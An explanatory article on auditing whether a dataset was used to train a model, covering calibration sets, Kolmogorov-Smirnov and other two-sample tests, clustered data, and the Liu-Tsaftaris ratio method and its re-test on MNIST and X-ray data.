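# Auditing whether a dataset was used to train a model by comparing its outputs with those on a calibration set

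## What a dataset audit asks and what the auditor needs

A dataset audit is a statistical check on whether a developer trained a machine learning model on a particular dataset. The auditor can give the model inputs and record its outputs, but cannot look at the training data.

*Have you forgotten?* (Liu and Tsaftaris, 2020) describes a case in which several hospitals pool their scans to train a shared model that tells healthy patients from sick ones. One hospital then leaves and asks the others to delete its scans and remove their influence from the model, since deleting the files doesn't change a model already trained on them. The others say they have done both, and the hospital wants to verify this.

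Even after a hospital's scans have been honestly removed from the training data, the model often reads them about as well as before. In *Lethe*, a benchmark of removal methods for medical imaging, Chen and Shu (2026) trained models to outline polyps and skin lesions on images divided among simulated hospitals. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. On one set of polyp images, the model scored 0.570 on the departing hospital's images while they were in the training data, and 0.557 after complete retraining without them. On the skin lesions, the two scores were 0.860 and 0.864. The other hospitals' images had taught the model nearly everything it needed, so its skill at the task is weak evidence of whose data it learned from, and the auditor has to look for a subtler difference.

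Auditors call the shared model the target model and the hospital's scans the query dataset. The auditor also needs a calibration set, which is data that was certainly not used to train the target, such as scans made after the model left the hospital. Copyright disputes can be set up the same way. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, imagine a writer whose published books are the query dataset and whose unpublished drafts are the calibration set. Companies can also audit themselves. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers an internal auditor who already knows the training data and wants to know how much an outsider could infer about it.

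### Why training leaves a trace

Training searches for parameters that make the loss small on the training items. For a classifier, the loss on one item is usually the negative logarithm of the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the true label. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a confidence of 0.60 gives a loss of about 0.51. The model lowers the loss partly by learning general features, such as what a diseased heart looks like, which help on any scan. It also learns accidental features of the training scans, such as a smudge or an odd crop, which help only on those scans. Confidence is therefore somewhat higher on the training items than on new items of the same kind.

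*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) derives the trace that training leaves in a linear classifier simple enough to solve by hand. Each input has some features that determine its label, plus D features of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier passes once over m training items, and its weights on the noise features become the sum of the noise in all m items, each signed by its label. When it scores a training item, the sum includes that item's own noise, which adds Dσ² on average to the margin by which the classifier gets the item right. A new item's noise is not in the sum and adds nothing on average, so the trace is a gap of Dσ² between the average margins on training items and new items.

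The gap is hard to see for a single item because noise from all the other training items also enters the score. This noise has a typical spread of σ²√(mD), and the gap is only √(D/m) times that spread, which comes to 0.13 with 900 noise features and 50,000 training items. Maini and colleagues put the chance of judging one item correctly at 0.526, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. (The formula printed in the paper gives nearer 0.54, which doesn't affect the argument.) Averaging over all 50,000 items leaves the gap unchanged but shrinks the spread by a factor of more than 150, making the gap over 20 times the spread. They calculate that a verdict on the whole set is then wrong about once in 10²⁶ tries. No real audit comes near that figure, but averaging still helps because it divides the noise in n independent scores by √n and leaves a systematic difference unchanged.

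Single training items also leave only weak traces in real models. Deciding whether one item was in the training data is called membership inference. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, guessed correctly 90.4% of the time when an image classifier had trained on unaltered images, and 68.0% when it had trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies, which is the normal practice. Membership inference is harder still on language models, because developers often pass over the training text only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to measure how well one of the strongest known methods works. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training item above a random unseen one, stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way. For one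 small model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

Dataset inference pools such scores into one verdict for the whole dataset, which is also closer to what people want to know. Mu, Pang and Zhu (2022) argue in *Data Provenance via Differential Auditing* that someone whose photographs may have gone into a face recognition model cares whether the developer used her photographs, not whether one particular picture was among them.

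### Two jobs for a calibration set

An auditor needs a baseline to interpret a model's high confidence on the query dataset, because a model can also be confident on easy scans it wasn't trained on. A calibration set can provide this baseline in two ways.

The auditor can run the target model on both the query dataset and the calibration set, then compare the two lists of scores. This takes little compute because it involves no training. But the two sets must be identically distributed, meaning that the same process produced both and they can differ systematically only in whether they were used for training.

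Alternatively, the auditor can train a new model on the calibration set, copying the target's design as closely as possible. This calibration model stands in for a target that never had the query dataset. The auditor feeds the query dataset to both models and compares their scores. (Strictly, this job requires only that the calibration set contain no query items.)

Feeding the calibration set to the target model depends mainly on how similar the calibration data are to the audited data, while training a calibration model depends mainly on how similar the two models are. Suppose the departed hospital had a newer scanner than the others, so its images are sharper. The target model gives them an average confidence of 0.93, and gives calibration scans from an older machine 0.88. That gap of 0.05 could come entirely from the sharpness, an instance of what statisticians call distribution shift.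 A calibration model would also do well on sharp images, and if it gives the hospital's scans 0.92, the gap shrinks to 0.01. But if the auditor could find only a tenth as many scans as the consortium had, the calibration model will be worse at everything. It may give the hospital's scans 0.85, which produces a gap of 0.08 that also has nothing to do with membership.

In 2018, Sablayrolles and colleagues compared a model's confidence on two sets of images to find out whether it had been trained on the images reserved for evaluation. Liu and Tsaftaris introduced the calibration model in 2020, for the case of the departing hospital. In 2021, Huang, Li and Li proposed in *EMA* to judge each item separately and then pool the judgements. That same year, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot presented dataset inference as a way to prove that a rival had stolen a model or its data. Maini and Jia's group adapted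 the idea to language models in 2024.

### From a difference to a verdict

Any two sets of scans will differ a little by chance. The auditor uses a statistical test to determine how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

Suppose the auditor has 20 of the hospital's scans and a large calibration set, feeds both to the target model, and has decided beforehand to look at a confidence of 0.9. The cumulative distribution of a list of scores gives, for any value, the share of items at or below it. For the calibration set the share at 0.9 is 0.50, so half of the unseen scans score higher than that. For the hospital's scans it is 0.25, because 15 of the 20 score higher. The vertical gap between the two curves at this point is 0.25. (The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which several audits use, is the largest such gap anywhere along the curves.)

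The null hypothesis, the assumption that the auditor tries to reject, is that the consortium did not use the hospital's scans. If it is true, and the hospital's scans are otherwise like the calibration scans, each hospital scan has an even chance of scoring above 0.9. Counting the scans that score above 0.9 is then like counting heads in 20 fair coin tosses, where the probability of 15 or more heads is 0.021. This is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.021 doesn't make it 98% likely that the consortium used the scans.

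The auditor picks a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and returns a verdict of "used" when the p-value falls below it. With 20 scans, at least 15 must score above 0.9 for this verdict, which would happen 2.1% of the time if the consortium had not used the scans. The power of the test is the probability that it detects real use. If training on a scan raises its chance of scoring above 0.9 from 50% to 70%, the power with 20 scans is only 42%, so a finding of "no evidence of use" is very weak evidence that the consortium did not use them. With 100 scans, the cut-off becomes 59, a consortium that had not used the scans would get a verdict of "used" 4.4% of the time, and the power rises to 99%.

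More data does not correct a wrong baseline. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, stress that the p-value of such a comparison is meaningful only if the calibration set is both unseen and identically distributed with the query dataset. In the example, if the hospital's sharper images score above 0.9 in 60% of cases without any training on them, the audit wrongly accuses the consortium 13% of the time with 20 scans and 62% of the time with 100. The error rate rises because a larger sample makes the test better at detecting a difference, whatever its cause.

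### Which error is the false positive

Work on data removal is confusing on this point because researchers often count "removed" as the positive result. For Huang and colleagues, a "false positive" is a dataset that the developer used but the audit declared removed. Their null hypothesis is also reversed. It is that the dataset was in the training data, so a small p-value is evidence of removal. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses the opposite labels for the same problem. Its null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data, and its false positive is an honest provider accused of keeping the data.

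From here on, a false positive is a verdict of "used" for a dataset that the developer did not use, and a false negative is a verdict of "not used" for one that it did, even where the original paper reverses these labels. In the hospital's case, a false positive is a false accusation against the consortium, and a false negative leads the hospital to believe that the model was not trained on its patients' scans when it was.

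The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from a weak test. An auditor with few scans will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis, which favors the consortium if the null is "not used" and counts against it if the null is "used". Either way, failing to detect use is poor proof of removal. Sun and Wei (2026) raise this objection in *SMI* to the whole practice of certifying removal by membership inference.

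### What the auditor can get from the model

The choice of procedure depends mostly on access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- |
| Probabilities or loss | Feed the query dataset and the calibration set to the target and compare the scores |
| Probabilities and the training recipe | Also train a calibration model that imitates the target |
| Text only | Build reference models with and without the query dataset, and see which ones the target's answers resemble |
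| Text, and the right to fine-tune the target | Train the target further on part of the query dataset, and compare how far its answers move with the movement for calibration data |

The training recipe is the type of model and how its developer trained it. A member of a hospital consortium may well know the recipe, but an outsider auditing a commercial product usually does not. Mu and colleagues count this lack of knowledge among the main practical obstacles to audits that rely on imitation models.

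The last two rows are recent methods designed for commercial language models. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as models that return only text, and observes that companies have little incentive to reveal more. Its method is to fine-tune a set of reference models on the query dataset, keep untouched copies of the same models, and measure which group the target is closer to. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. It relies on the observation that training a model further on data it was already trained on shifts its answers more than training it on new data does.

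Papers use the names for these levels of access inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues use "black-box" for access to text alone, while Huang and colleagues use it for an auditor who has the probabilities and the training algorithm. Liu and Tsaftaris call nearly the same level of access "gray-box". Below, black-box access means seeing only the final answer, and grey-box access means seeing probabilities or loss as well.

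Access can also change during a dispute. Maini and Jia's group assume that a dispute involves the owner of the data, the company that provides the model, and an arbiter such as a law enforcement agency. The owner sees only what any customer sees, but the arbiter may be able to make the company disclose the loss on each text, and can then run a test that the owner could not. If the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its parameters, anyone with enough hardware can compute the probabilities directly.

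## Testing the query dataset against unseen data on the same model

The cheapest audit trains nothing. The auditor compares the target model's scores on the query dataset and the calibration set in five steps:

1. Fix the score, the test and the significance level α (the rate of false positives the auditor will accept) before looking at any results.
2. Run every item in both sets through the target model and write down one score per item, usually the confidence in the true label. If the labels are unknown, the highest probability the model gives to any label will do.
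3. Draw the cumulative curve of each set's scores.
4. Measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves.
5. Compare the distance with a threshold that depends on α and on the sizes of the two sets.

In symbols, let F(x) be the curve for the calibration set and H(x) the curve for the query dataset. The KS distance D is the largest value of |F(x) − H(x)| over all x. For n query items and m calibration items, the threshold is

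t = c(α) · √((n + m) / (nm)), where c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2)).

This formula, an approximation for large samples, goes back to the statistician Nikolai Smirnov. If the same process produced both sets and the developer trained on neither, D exceeds t with a probability of about α. At α = 0.05, c is 1.358. With 1,000 items on each side, the square root is 0.0447, so t is about 0.061.

Suppose the departed hospital has 1,000 scans, the auditor has found 1,000 calibration scans, and the curves look like this:

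| Confidence | Share of hospital scans at or below it | Share of calibration scans at or below it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

If no confidence level between these rows has a larger gap, D is 0.09, which is above the threshold. Solving Smirnov's formula for α gives the p-value, p ≈ 2·exp(−2D²·nm/(n + m)), which here is 0.0006.

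Even two sets from the same process show some gap, typically a KS distance of about 0.04 for sets of 1,000. The threshold for sets of that size is 0.061, rather than the 0.044 it would be for a single confidence level chosen in advance, because the test uses the largest gap across the whole range. The size of the smaller set limits how small a gap the audit can detect. If the hospital has only 100 scans, the threshold is 0.142 with 1,000 calibration scans and still 0.136 with an unlimited number.

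### When the developer used only part of the dataset

A developer may have trained on some of the query dataset and not the rest. Call the items in the training data members and all others non-members. Let q be the share of the query dataset that are members, and let M(x) be the cumulative curve of the members' scores. If the non-members in the query dataset behave like the calibration set, the query curve is a mixture:

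H(x) = q·M(x) + (1 − q)·F(x).

Subtracting this from F(x) gives F(x) − H(x) = q·(F(x) − M(x)). So if G is the KS distance between members and non-members, the distance between the query dataset and the calibration set is qG plus noise.

With G = 0.2 and 1,000 items on each side, qG reaches the threshold of 0.061 when q is roughly 0.3. If training shifts all the members' scores by the same amount, the audit then detects use about 75% of the time, because noise at any point along the curves can push the observed gap over the threshold. At q = 0.4, it detects use about 90% of the time. At q = 0.1, the true gap is 0.02, half the gap that chance alone typically produces.

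Larger sets let the test detect use of a smaller fraction q of the dataset, but the required size grows as 1/q². Setting qG equal to t gives a required size of 2c²/(qG)² items in each set. For G = 0.2, that is about 92 items if the developer used the whole dataset, 370 if they used half, and 9,200 if they used a tenth.

The same dilution appears in experiments on changes unrelated to membership. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and tested whether a classifier's outputs on the resulting set differed from its outputs on unaltered images. With 50 images, their KS tests detected the change in 24% of trials when it affected a tenth of the images, 52% when it affected half, and 61% when it affected all of them. With 1,000 images, the rates were 54%, 72% and 84%.

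In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) fine-tuned a language model for ten passes over 10,000 synthetic documents, then audited collections of 30 to 100 documents that contained a known share of members. The test detected use in 9% to 26% of collections, depending on their size, when the share was 10%, and in 97% to 100% when it was 50%. The scores benefited from a scoring rule fitted on documents already known to be members or non-members, which an outside auditor might not have.

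### The ImageNet leakage experiment

Sablayrolles and colleagues built their 2018 test to catch cheating on ImageNet, a public benchmark for image classifiers. Competitors train on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes and often report their accuracy on 50,000 validation images whose labels are public. A competitor who also trained on the validation images would get a better score. The separate test set has secret labels, so its images can serve as the calibration set.

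The researchers trained two standard classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on the training set plus a fixed number of validation images from each class. They then ran a KS test between the validation and test images, using the model's highest probability as the score.

| Leaked images per class | Share of the validation set | p-value, ResNet-18 | p-value, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.888 | 0.494 |
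| 2 | 4% | 0.228 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 20% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 40% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

They conclude that the test cannot establish leakage at five images per class or fewer. But the VGG-16 result at five images per class would count as a detection at α = 0.05, though not at 0.01, so the auditor has to fix α beforehand.

The sets were large enough for the test to detect very small differences. If the researchers compared all 50,000 validation images with all 100,000 test images, the threshold at α = 0.05 was 0.0074. The p-values at five images per class imply KS distances of about 0.007 for ResNet-18 and 0.009 for VGG-16. Since q was 0.1, the distance G between trained and untrained images was perhaps 0.07 to 0.09, less than half the 0.2 assumed above. With G in that range, an auditor with 1,000 images in each set would need about three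 quarters of the query dataset to be members for qG to reach the threshold.

In a related experiment, the researchers drew a group of images entirely from one source and assigned it to whichever of two known curves was closer. About 500 images were enough to tell training images from validation images. This is easier than an audit because it uses the curve for known training images as well as the curve for unseen ones. Only 10 to 20 images were enough to tell ImageNet's training images from unrelated photographs, but those two sets differ mostly in what the pictures show, not in whether the model was trained on them, which is an extreme case of distribution shift.

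### Why the test should be one-sided

The KS distance does not depend on which curve is higher, so it also grows when the model is less confident on the query dataset than on the calibration set. Training on the query dataset should not cause that. *KS(conf)* (2018) applies a KS test to a classifier's confidences to detect when the classifier is receiving images of a kind it was not built for. Blurred or badly exposed scans could therefore produce a large KS distance even if the model was never trained on them.

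A one-sided test counts only differences in the direction that training would cause. For text, *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tests only whether perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is lower on the published version of a dataset. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) similarly describes the usual null hypothesis: the mean membership score of the query dataset is no higher than that of the non-members.

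The one-sided KS distance is the largest value of F(x) − H(x), without the absolute value. In the threshold, c becomes √(−½ ln α), which is 1.224 at α = 0.05. With 1,000 items on each side, the threshold falls from 0.061 to 0.055, and the share of members needed when G = 0.2 falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The auditor must choose the direction before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards roughly doubles the false positive rate. A large gap in the opposite direction suggests that the calibration set is unlike the query dataset.

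### Choosing another statistic

The KS distance is one of several ways to compare two sets of scores.

| Statistic | What it compares | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KS distance | The largest gap between the cumulative curves | Very strong traces in a few items |
| t-test | The mean scores | Changes of spread or shape that leave the means equal |
| Mann-Whitney test | How often a query item outranks a calibration item | How far it outranks it, and changes of spread |
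| Maximum mean discrepancy | Whole vectors of probabilities | Small differences, when noise in the other outputs hides them |

Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, divides the difference in means by its standard error, √(s₁²/n + s₂²/m), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets' scores. It is the better choice when training raises every member's score by a similar amount. If the scores follow a bell curve, G = 0.2 corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation. With that shift and 1,000 items in each set, a one-sided t-test has about the same power at q = 0.21 as the one-sided KS test at q = 0.27.

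The t-test is also better at detecting a few heavily memorized items. Suppose the developer used only 3% of the query dataset, but training raised those items' scores by five standard deviations. The KS distance cannot rise by more than 0.03, well under the threshold, because it depends only on how many scores moved. The mean rises by 0.15 standard deviations, which typically gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002.

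Because the test is sensitive to extreme scores, a few outliers can dominate the result. *STAMP Your Content* therefore clips the top 5% of outliers before its t-test. In the example just given, clipping the highest 5% of scores would remove most of the evidence along with the outliers.

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, so outliers have little effect on it. It estimates the probability that a random query item scores higher than a random calibration item. If a fraction q of the query items was used in training and the AUC between members and non-members is A, the expected value is 0.5 + q(A − 0.5). Partial use therefore moves the value toward 0.5, just as it shrinks the KS distance. For a uniform shift, the test is almost as powerful as the t-test. When 3% of the items are heavily memorized, it typically gives a p-value of 0.12, which is not significant at the 5% level,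 because it ignores how far those items' scores exceed the rest.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, choose between these two tests by sample size. They use a t-test for collections of documents, which give more than 30 scores, and Mann-Whitney for a single document cut into fewer than 30 passages, because so few scores may be far from normally distributed.

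With tests based on order, the auditor also doesn't have to choose a scale. The KS and Mann-Whitney tests give the same result for confidence and for loss, except that the direction is reversed, because loss always falls as confidence rises. The result of a t-test can change with the scale, since confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly equal as they stand but far apart when converted to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a confidence p.

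#### Does shape matter?

Niu and colleagues object to t-tests because two sets of scores can have the same mean and still differ in spread or shape. They use the energy distance instead. To compute it, they take twice the average distance between a query score and a calibration score, then subtract both the average distance between two query scores and the average distance between two calibration scores. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

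In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) prefer the KS test to the t-test and the Wilcoxon test for the same reason. They fine-tuned a language model on 90% of a set of questions about fictional authors, and scored each question by the probability the model assigned to wrong answers relative to the right one. A KS test comparing the scores of the training questions with those of the remaining 10% gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. This was an easy case, because the model had made five passes over the training data and the same procedure had generated all the questions.

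The objection is weaker for an audit than for a general comparison of distributions. Training should raise the scores of members and therefore the mean. If the spread changes but the mean does not, a difference between the two kinds of data is at least as likely an explanation as training. An auditor who tests for any difference at all should therefore check that the query scores are higher before concluding that the dataset was used.

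#### Using all the probabilities

An auditor can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare all the label probabilities a classifier returns for the two datasets. The MMD relies on a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for similar outputs and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two outputs from the query dataset, plus the same average for the calibration set, minus twice the average similarity between an output from one and an output from the other. If the sets are alike, these terms cancel and the squared MMD is zero.

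The simpler alternative is to run a separate KS test on each label's probability. With K labels, the auditor declares a difference if the smallest p-value is below α/K (the Bonferroni correction). Rabanser and colleagues compared this method with MMD on classifiers with ten labels, and the KS tests did better than they had expected. With 1,000 images, the KS tests detected 70% of the changes and MMD detected 50%. With 100 images, the figures were 47% and 35%.

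One score per item is also preferable in a dataset audit because the full vector reflects what an image shows as well as how well the model fits it. Rabanser and colleagues' experiments included, among other changes, removing images of one class. In the hospital's case, a larger share of sick patients among the query scans would shift the probabilities for both labels, and MMD could detect that shift even if no scan were a member. Confidence in the true label is less affected by this problem, but it could still shift because sick patients may be harder to classify.

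The choice of score can matter more than the choice of test. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) tested whether scores were distributed differently for members (texts in the training data) and non-members, using Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. In one of the study's three set-ups, plain loss differed detectably in 17% of comparisons for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Subtracting another language model's loss on the same text raised this to 79%. For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the rates were 8% and 4% respectively. The texts were of the same kind for both models, so the rise with model size suggests memorization. But the subtracted loss also had the lowest AUC in the study, so the two distributions can differ detectably without members consistently scoring above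 non-members.

### P-values by shuffling

Smirnov's formula needs large samples and scores without ties. Many audits have small samples and tied scores. Ties occur, for example, when the model returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. A permutation test avoids both problems and works with any of the statistics above.

The auditor computes the statistic once on the real data. Then the auditor pools all the scores, deals them out at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the statistic again. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

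p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so p can never be zero. With 99 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and with 9,999 it is 0.0001.

If the developer used none of the query dataset and the two sets are otherwise alike, the labels "query" and "calibration" are arbitrary, and the actual arrangement is one of many equally likely ones. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable. Niu and colleagues prove that when the scores are only approximately exchangeable, so that every event's probability is within δ of its probability under a single exchangeable distribution, the false positive rate is at most α + δ. This bound can be weak because δ is defined over all the scores jointly, so a slight difference between the two kinds of data, repeated over thousands of items,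 can make δ large.

### Scans from one patient, passages from one book

The procedures so far treat every item as a separate piece of evidence, even when the items are related, as twenty scans of one patient are. If the patient has unusually clear anatomy, the model will be confident on all twenty scans, whether or not it trained on any. Passages from one book are also related, because they share a style and a subject.

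By a standard approximation, if each patient contributes k scans and the scores of two scans from one patient have correlation ρ, the variance of an average over all scans is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent scans. Suppose the 1,000 scans on each side come from 50 patients with 20 scans each, and ρ is only 0.1. The factor is then 2.9, so 1,000 scans carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. The correct two-sided threshold rises from 0.061 to about 0.10, and the p-value for the observed gap of 0.09 rises from 0.0006 to 0.12. An auditor who kept the threshold of 0.061 would wrongly accuse the consortium about 55% of the time.

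The auditor can fix this by shuffling patients instead of scans. The auditor pools the 100 patients and splits them at random into two groups of 50, keeping all of a patient's scans together. Each shuffle produces two new cumulative curves and a new KS distance, and the p-value formula stays the same. To get a range of uncertainty around the difference in mean confidence, the auditor can use a bootstrap. This means drawing 50 patients from each side at random with replacement, so some patients may appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then takes every scan of each patient drawn, recomputes the difference, and repeats the process a few thousand times.

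The number of patients or books now limits how small the p-value can be. A writer with three published books and three unpublished ones may have thousands of passages to test, but there are only 20 ways to divide six books into two groups of three. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, however strongly the model has memorized the published books.

Another remedy is to reduce each patient or book to one score and test those scores. A plain average of passage scores can hide the evidence if the model memorized only a few passages. Niu and colleagues instead give extreme scores more weight. They find each passage's p-value, roughly the share of known non-member passages that score at least as high, convert it to cot(πp), and average the results over the document. A passage with p = 0.5 gets a value of 0, one with p = 0.01 gets about 32, and one with p = 0.001 gets about 318.

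The method was compared with plain averaging on scientific papers, each represented by eight long passages. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen papers, the method identified 15.6% of the training papers, compared with 7.4% for averaging. The AUCs were similar, at 0.755 and 0.760, so the method's advantage lies in the few papers with the strongest evidence.

Overlap between test collections can also make an audit method's error rate look more precisely measured than it is. Puerto and colleagues had about 4,800 unseen scientific papers to evaluate their method on, enough for only 48 separate collections of 100. They instead drew 1,000 collections that could share papers. This gives a smoother estimate of the error rate, but the 1,000 results are not independent because they all come from the same 4,800 papers.

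Shuffling by patient fails if all the query patients come from one hospital and all the calibration patients come from another. Anything peculiar to a hospital, such as its scanner, then affects every patient in that hospital's set. The independent unit is therefore the hospital, and each set contains only one.

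## Comparing the target with models the auditor trains

Peculiarities of the departed hospital's scans matter less when the auditor compares the target with a calibration model, because they affect both models' scores.

The method that Liu and Tsaftaris proposed in 2020 also uses a third model, which the auditor trains on the query dataset itself. It has five steps:

1. Train a query model on the query dataset, using the same design as the target.
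2. Collect a calibration set for the same task that contains none of the query items, and train a calibration model on it, again with the target's design.
3. Run the query dataset through the target, the query model and the calibration model. Record each model's confidence in the true labels and draw its cumulative curve.
4. Measure the KS distance between the target's curve and the query model's curve, then between the calibration model's curve and the query model's curve.
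5. Divide the target's distance by the calibration model's distance.

In symbols,

ρ = KS(target, query model) / KS(calibration model, query model).

The auditor concludes that the target used the query dataset if ρ is below 1, and that it has forgotten the dataset or never used it if ρ is 1 or more.

Suppose the widest gaps are all at a confidence of 0.90. The query model gives 2% of the hospital's scans a confidence of 0.90 or less, because it trained on all of them. The target does so for 41% of the scans, and the calibration model for 52%. The distance from the query model is then 0.39 for the target and 0.50 for the calibration model. The ratio of these distances is 0.78, so the verdict is "used".

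The division is needed because a target can come close to the query model without having trained on the query dataset. The other hospitals' scans may be so similar to the departed hospital's that the model does well on both. Liu and Tsaftaris point out that medical data sources often overlap, for example when one patient has visited several hospitals. A fixed limit on the target's distance would then lead to false accusations. The calibration model's distance is an estimate of how close a model can get by learning from related data alone. Liu and Tsaftaris recommend a large calibration set, since more data from the same domain should bring the calibration model closer to the query model. Its distance should then be nearer to the smallest distance an honest target could have.

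### Results on digits and heart scans

Liu and Tsaftaris tested the method on two tasks. For digit recognition, the query dataset was MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and the calibration set was SVHN (over 600,000 photographs of house numbers). For heart disease, they split cardiac MRI images of 150 patients by the strength of the scanner's magnet. The query dataset was 7,936 images from 3-tesla (3T) scanners, and the calibration set was 17,408 images from 1.5-tesla scanners.

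| Target's training data | Digits: distance | Digits: ratio | Heart scans: distance | Heart scans: ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query dataset only | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Half of the calibration set | 0.669 | 1.122 | 0.885 | 1.146 |
| Three quarters of the calibration set | 0.652 | 1.094 | 0.793 | 1.027 |
| All of the calibration set | 0.596 | 1.000 | 0.772 | 1.000 |
| Calibration set and 10% of the query dataset | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.579 | 0.750 |
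| Calibration set and 50% of the query dataset | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.529 | 0.685 |
| Calibration set and all of the query dataset | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.957 | 1.606 | not tested | not tested |

Each ratio is the distance beside it divided by the distance for the whole calibration set. For the target trained only on MNIST, this is 0.049/0.596 = 0.082. Every verdict in the table is correct, and the method detected the query dataset even when the developer had used only a tenth of it.

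But these tests were easy. The two ratios of exactly 1.000 are true by definition, because those targets were trained on the calibration set itself. In the other cases where the query dataset was not used, the targets were trained on unrelated photographs or on only part of the calibration set. A model with less training data does worse on the query dataset, which moves it away from the query model and pushes the ratio above 1.

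An auditor will more often have less data than the developer. Suppose an honest developer trained on all of SVHN and the auditor trained the calibration model on only half of it. From the same figures, the ratio would be 0.596/0.669 = 0.89, and the auditor would falsely accuse the developer. The same would happen with the heart scans, where the ratio would be 0.772/0.885 = 0.87.

The result for 10% of MNIST is also weaker evidence than it looks. That target was trained on 6,000 of the handwritten digits and not on the other 54,000. If its outputs had resembled the query model's on the 6,000 and the calibration model's on the rest, its distance would have been about 0.9 × 0.596 = 0.54. The actual distance was 0.056, so the target must have been confident on nearly all the digits it wasn't trained on. It had learned to recognize handwritten digits in general, and training on 6,000 from another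 collection might have worked just as well. For the heart scans, the same calculation gives 0.69, and the actual distance was 0.579.

Liu and Tsaftaris did not test unseen data from the same source as the query dataset. In the hospital's case, this would mean a consortium that deleted the hospital's scans but kept scans from another hospital with the same new scanner. An audit has to get this case right, because otherwise it detects only that the target was trained on similar data.

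### The 2021 re-test

Huang and colleagues ran that missing test the following year, comparing the ratio with their own method of judging each item separately. They trained a target model on 10,000 MNIST images, divided into five folds of 2,000, and used each fold in turn as a query dataset. They also audited 2,000 unseen MNIST images and 2,000 house numbers from SVHN. The calibration set was 1,000 other MNIST images, some of which they degraded with noise or rotation to imitate poor data.

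They repeated the experiment with chest X-rays. The target trained on 4,000 images in five folds of 800, and the calibration set was another 4,000 images from the same collection. The query datasets not used in training were 800 more images from that collection and 800 X-rays of children from a different one.

| Query dataset | Used in training? | Ratio | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST folds, 10% to 30% of calibration images degraded | Yes | 0.95 to 0.98 | "Used", correct |
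| MNIST folds, 40% or 50% degraded | Yes | 0.99 to 1.07 | "Not used" in 8 of 10 cases, wrong |
| Unseen MNIST, 10% to 50% degraded | No | 0.86 to 0.94 | "Used", wrong |
| House numbers, 10% to 50% degraded | No | 1.08 to 4.74 | "Not used", correct |
| X-ray folds, 0% to 40% degraded | Yes | 1.19 to 1.32 | "Not used", wrong |
| Unseen X-rays from the same collection, 0% to 40% degraded | No | 0.99 to 1.09 | "Used" with an undamaged calibration set, wrong; otherwise "not used", correct |
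| Children's X-rays, 0% to 40% degraded | No | 0.53 to 1.06 | "Used" in 4 of 5 cases, wrong |

(One sentence in the paper reverses the rule and takes a ratio of 1 or less to mean removal. The verdicts above follow the original rule.)

Moving the cut-off would not solve the problem. At every level of degradation in the table, the unseen MNIST images had a lower ratio than all five folds the target trained on, so any cut-off that flags those folds as used also flags the unseen images. The order is also wrong for the X-rays, where the used folds scored about 1.2 to 1.3 and the unseen images about 1.

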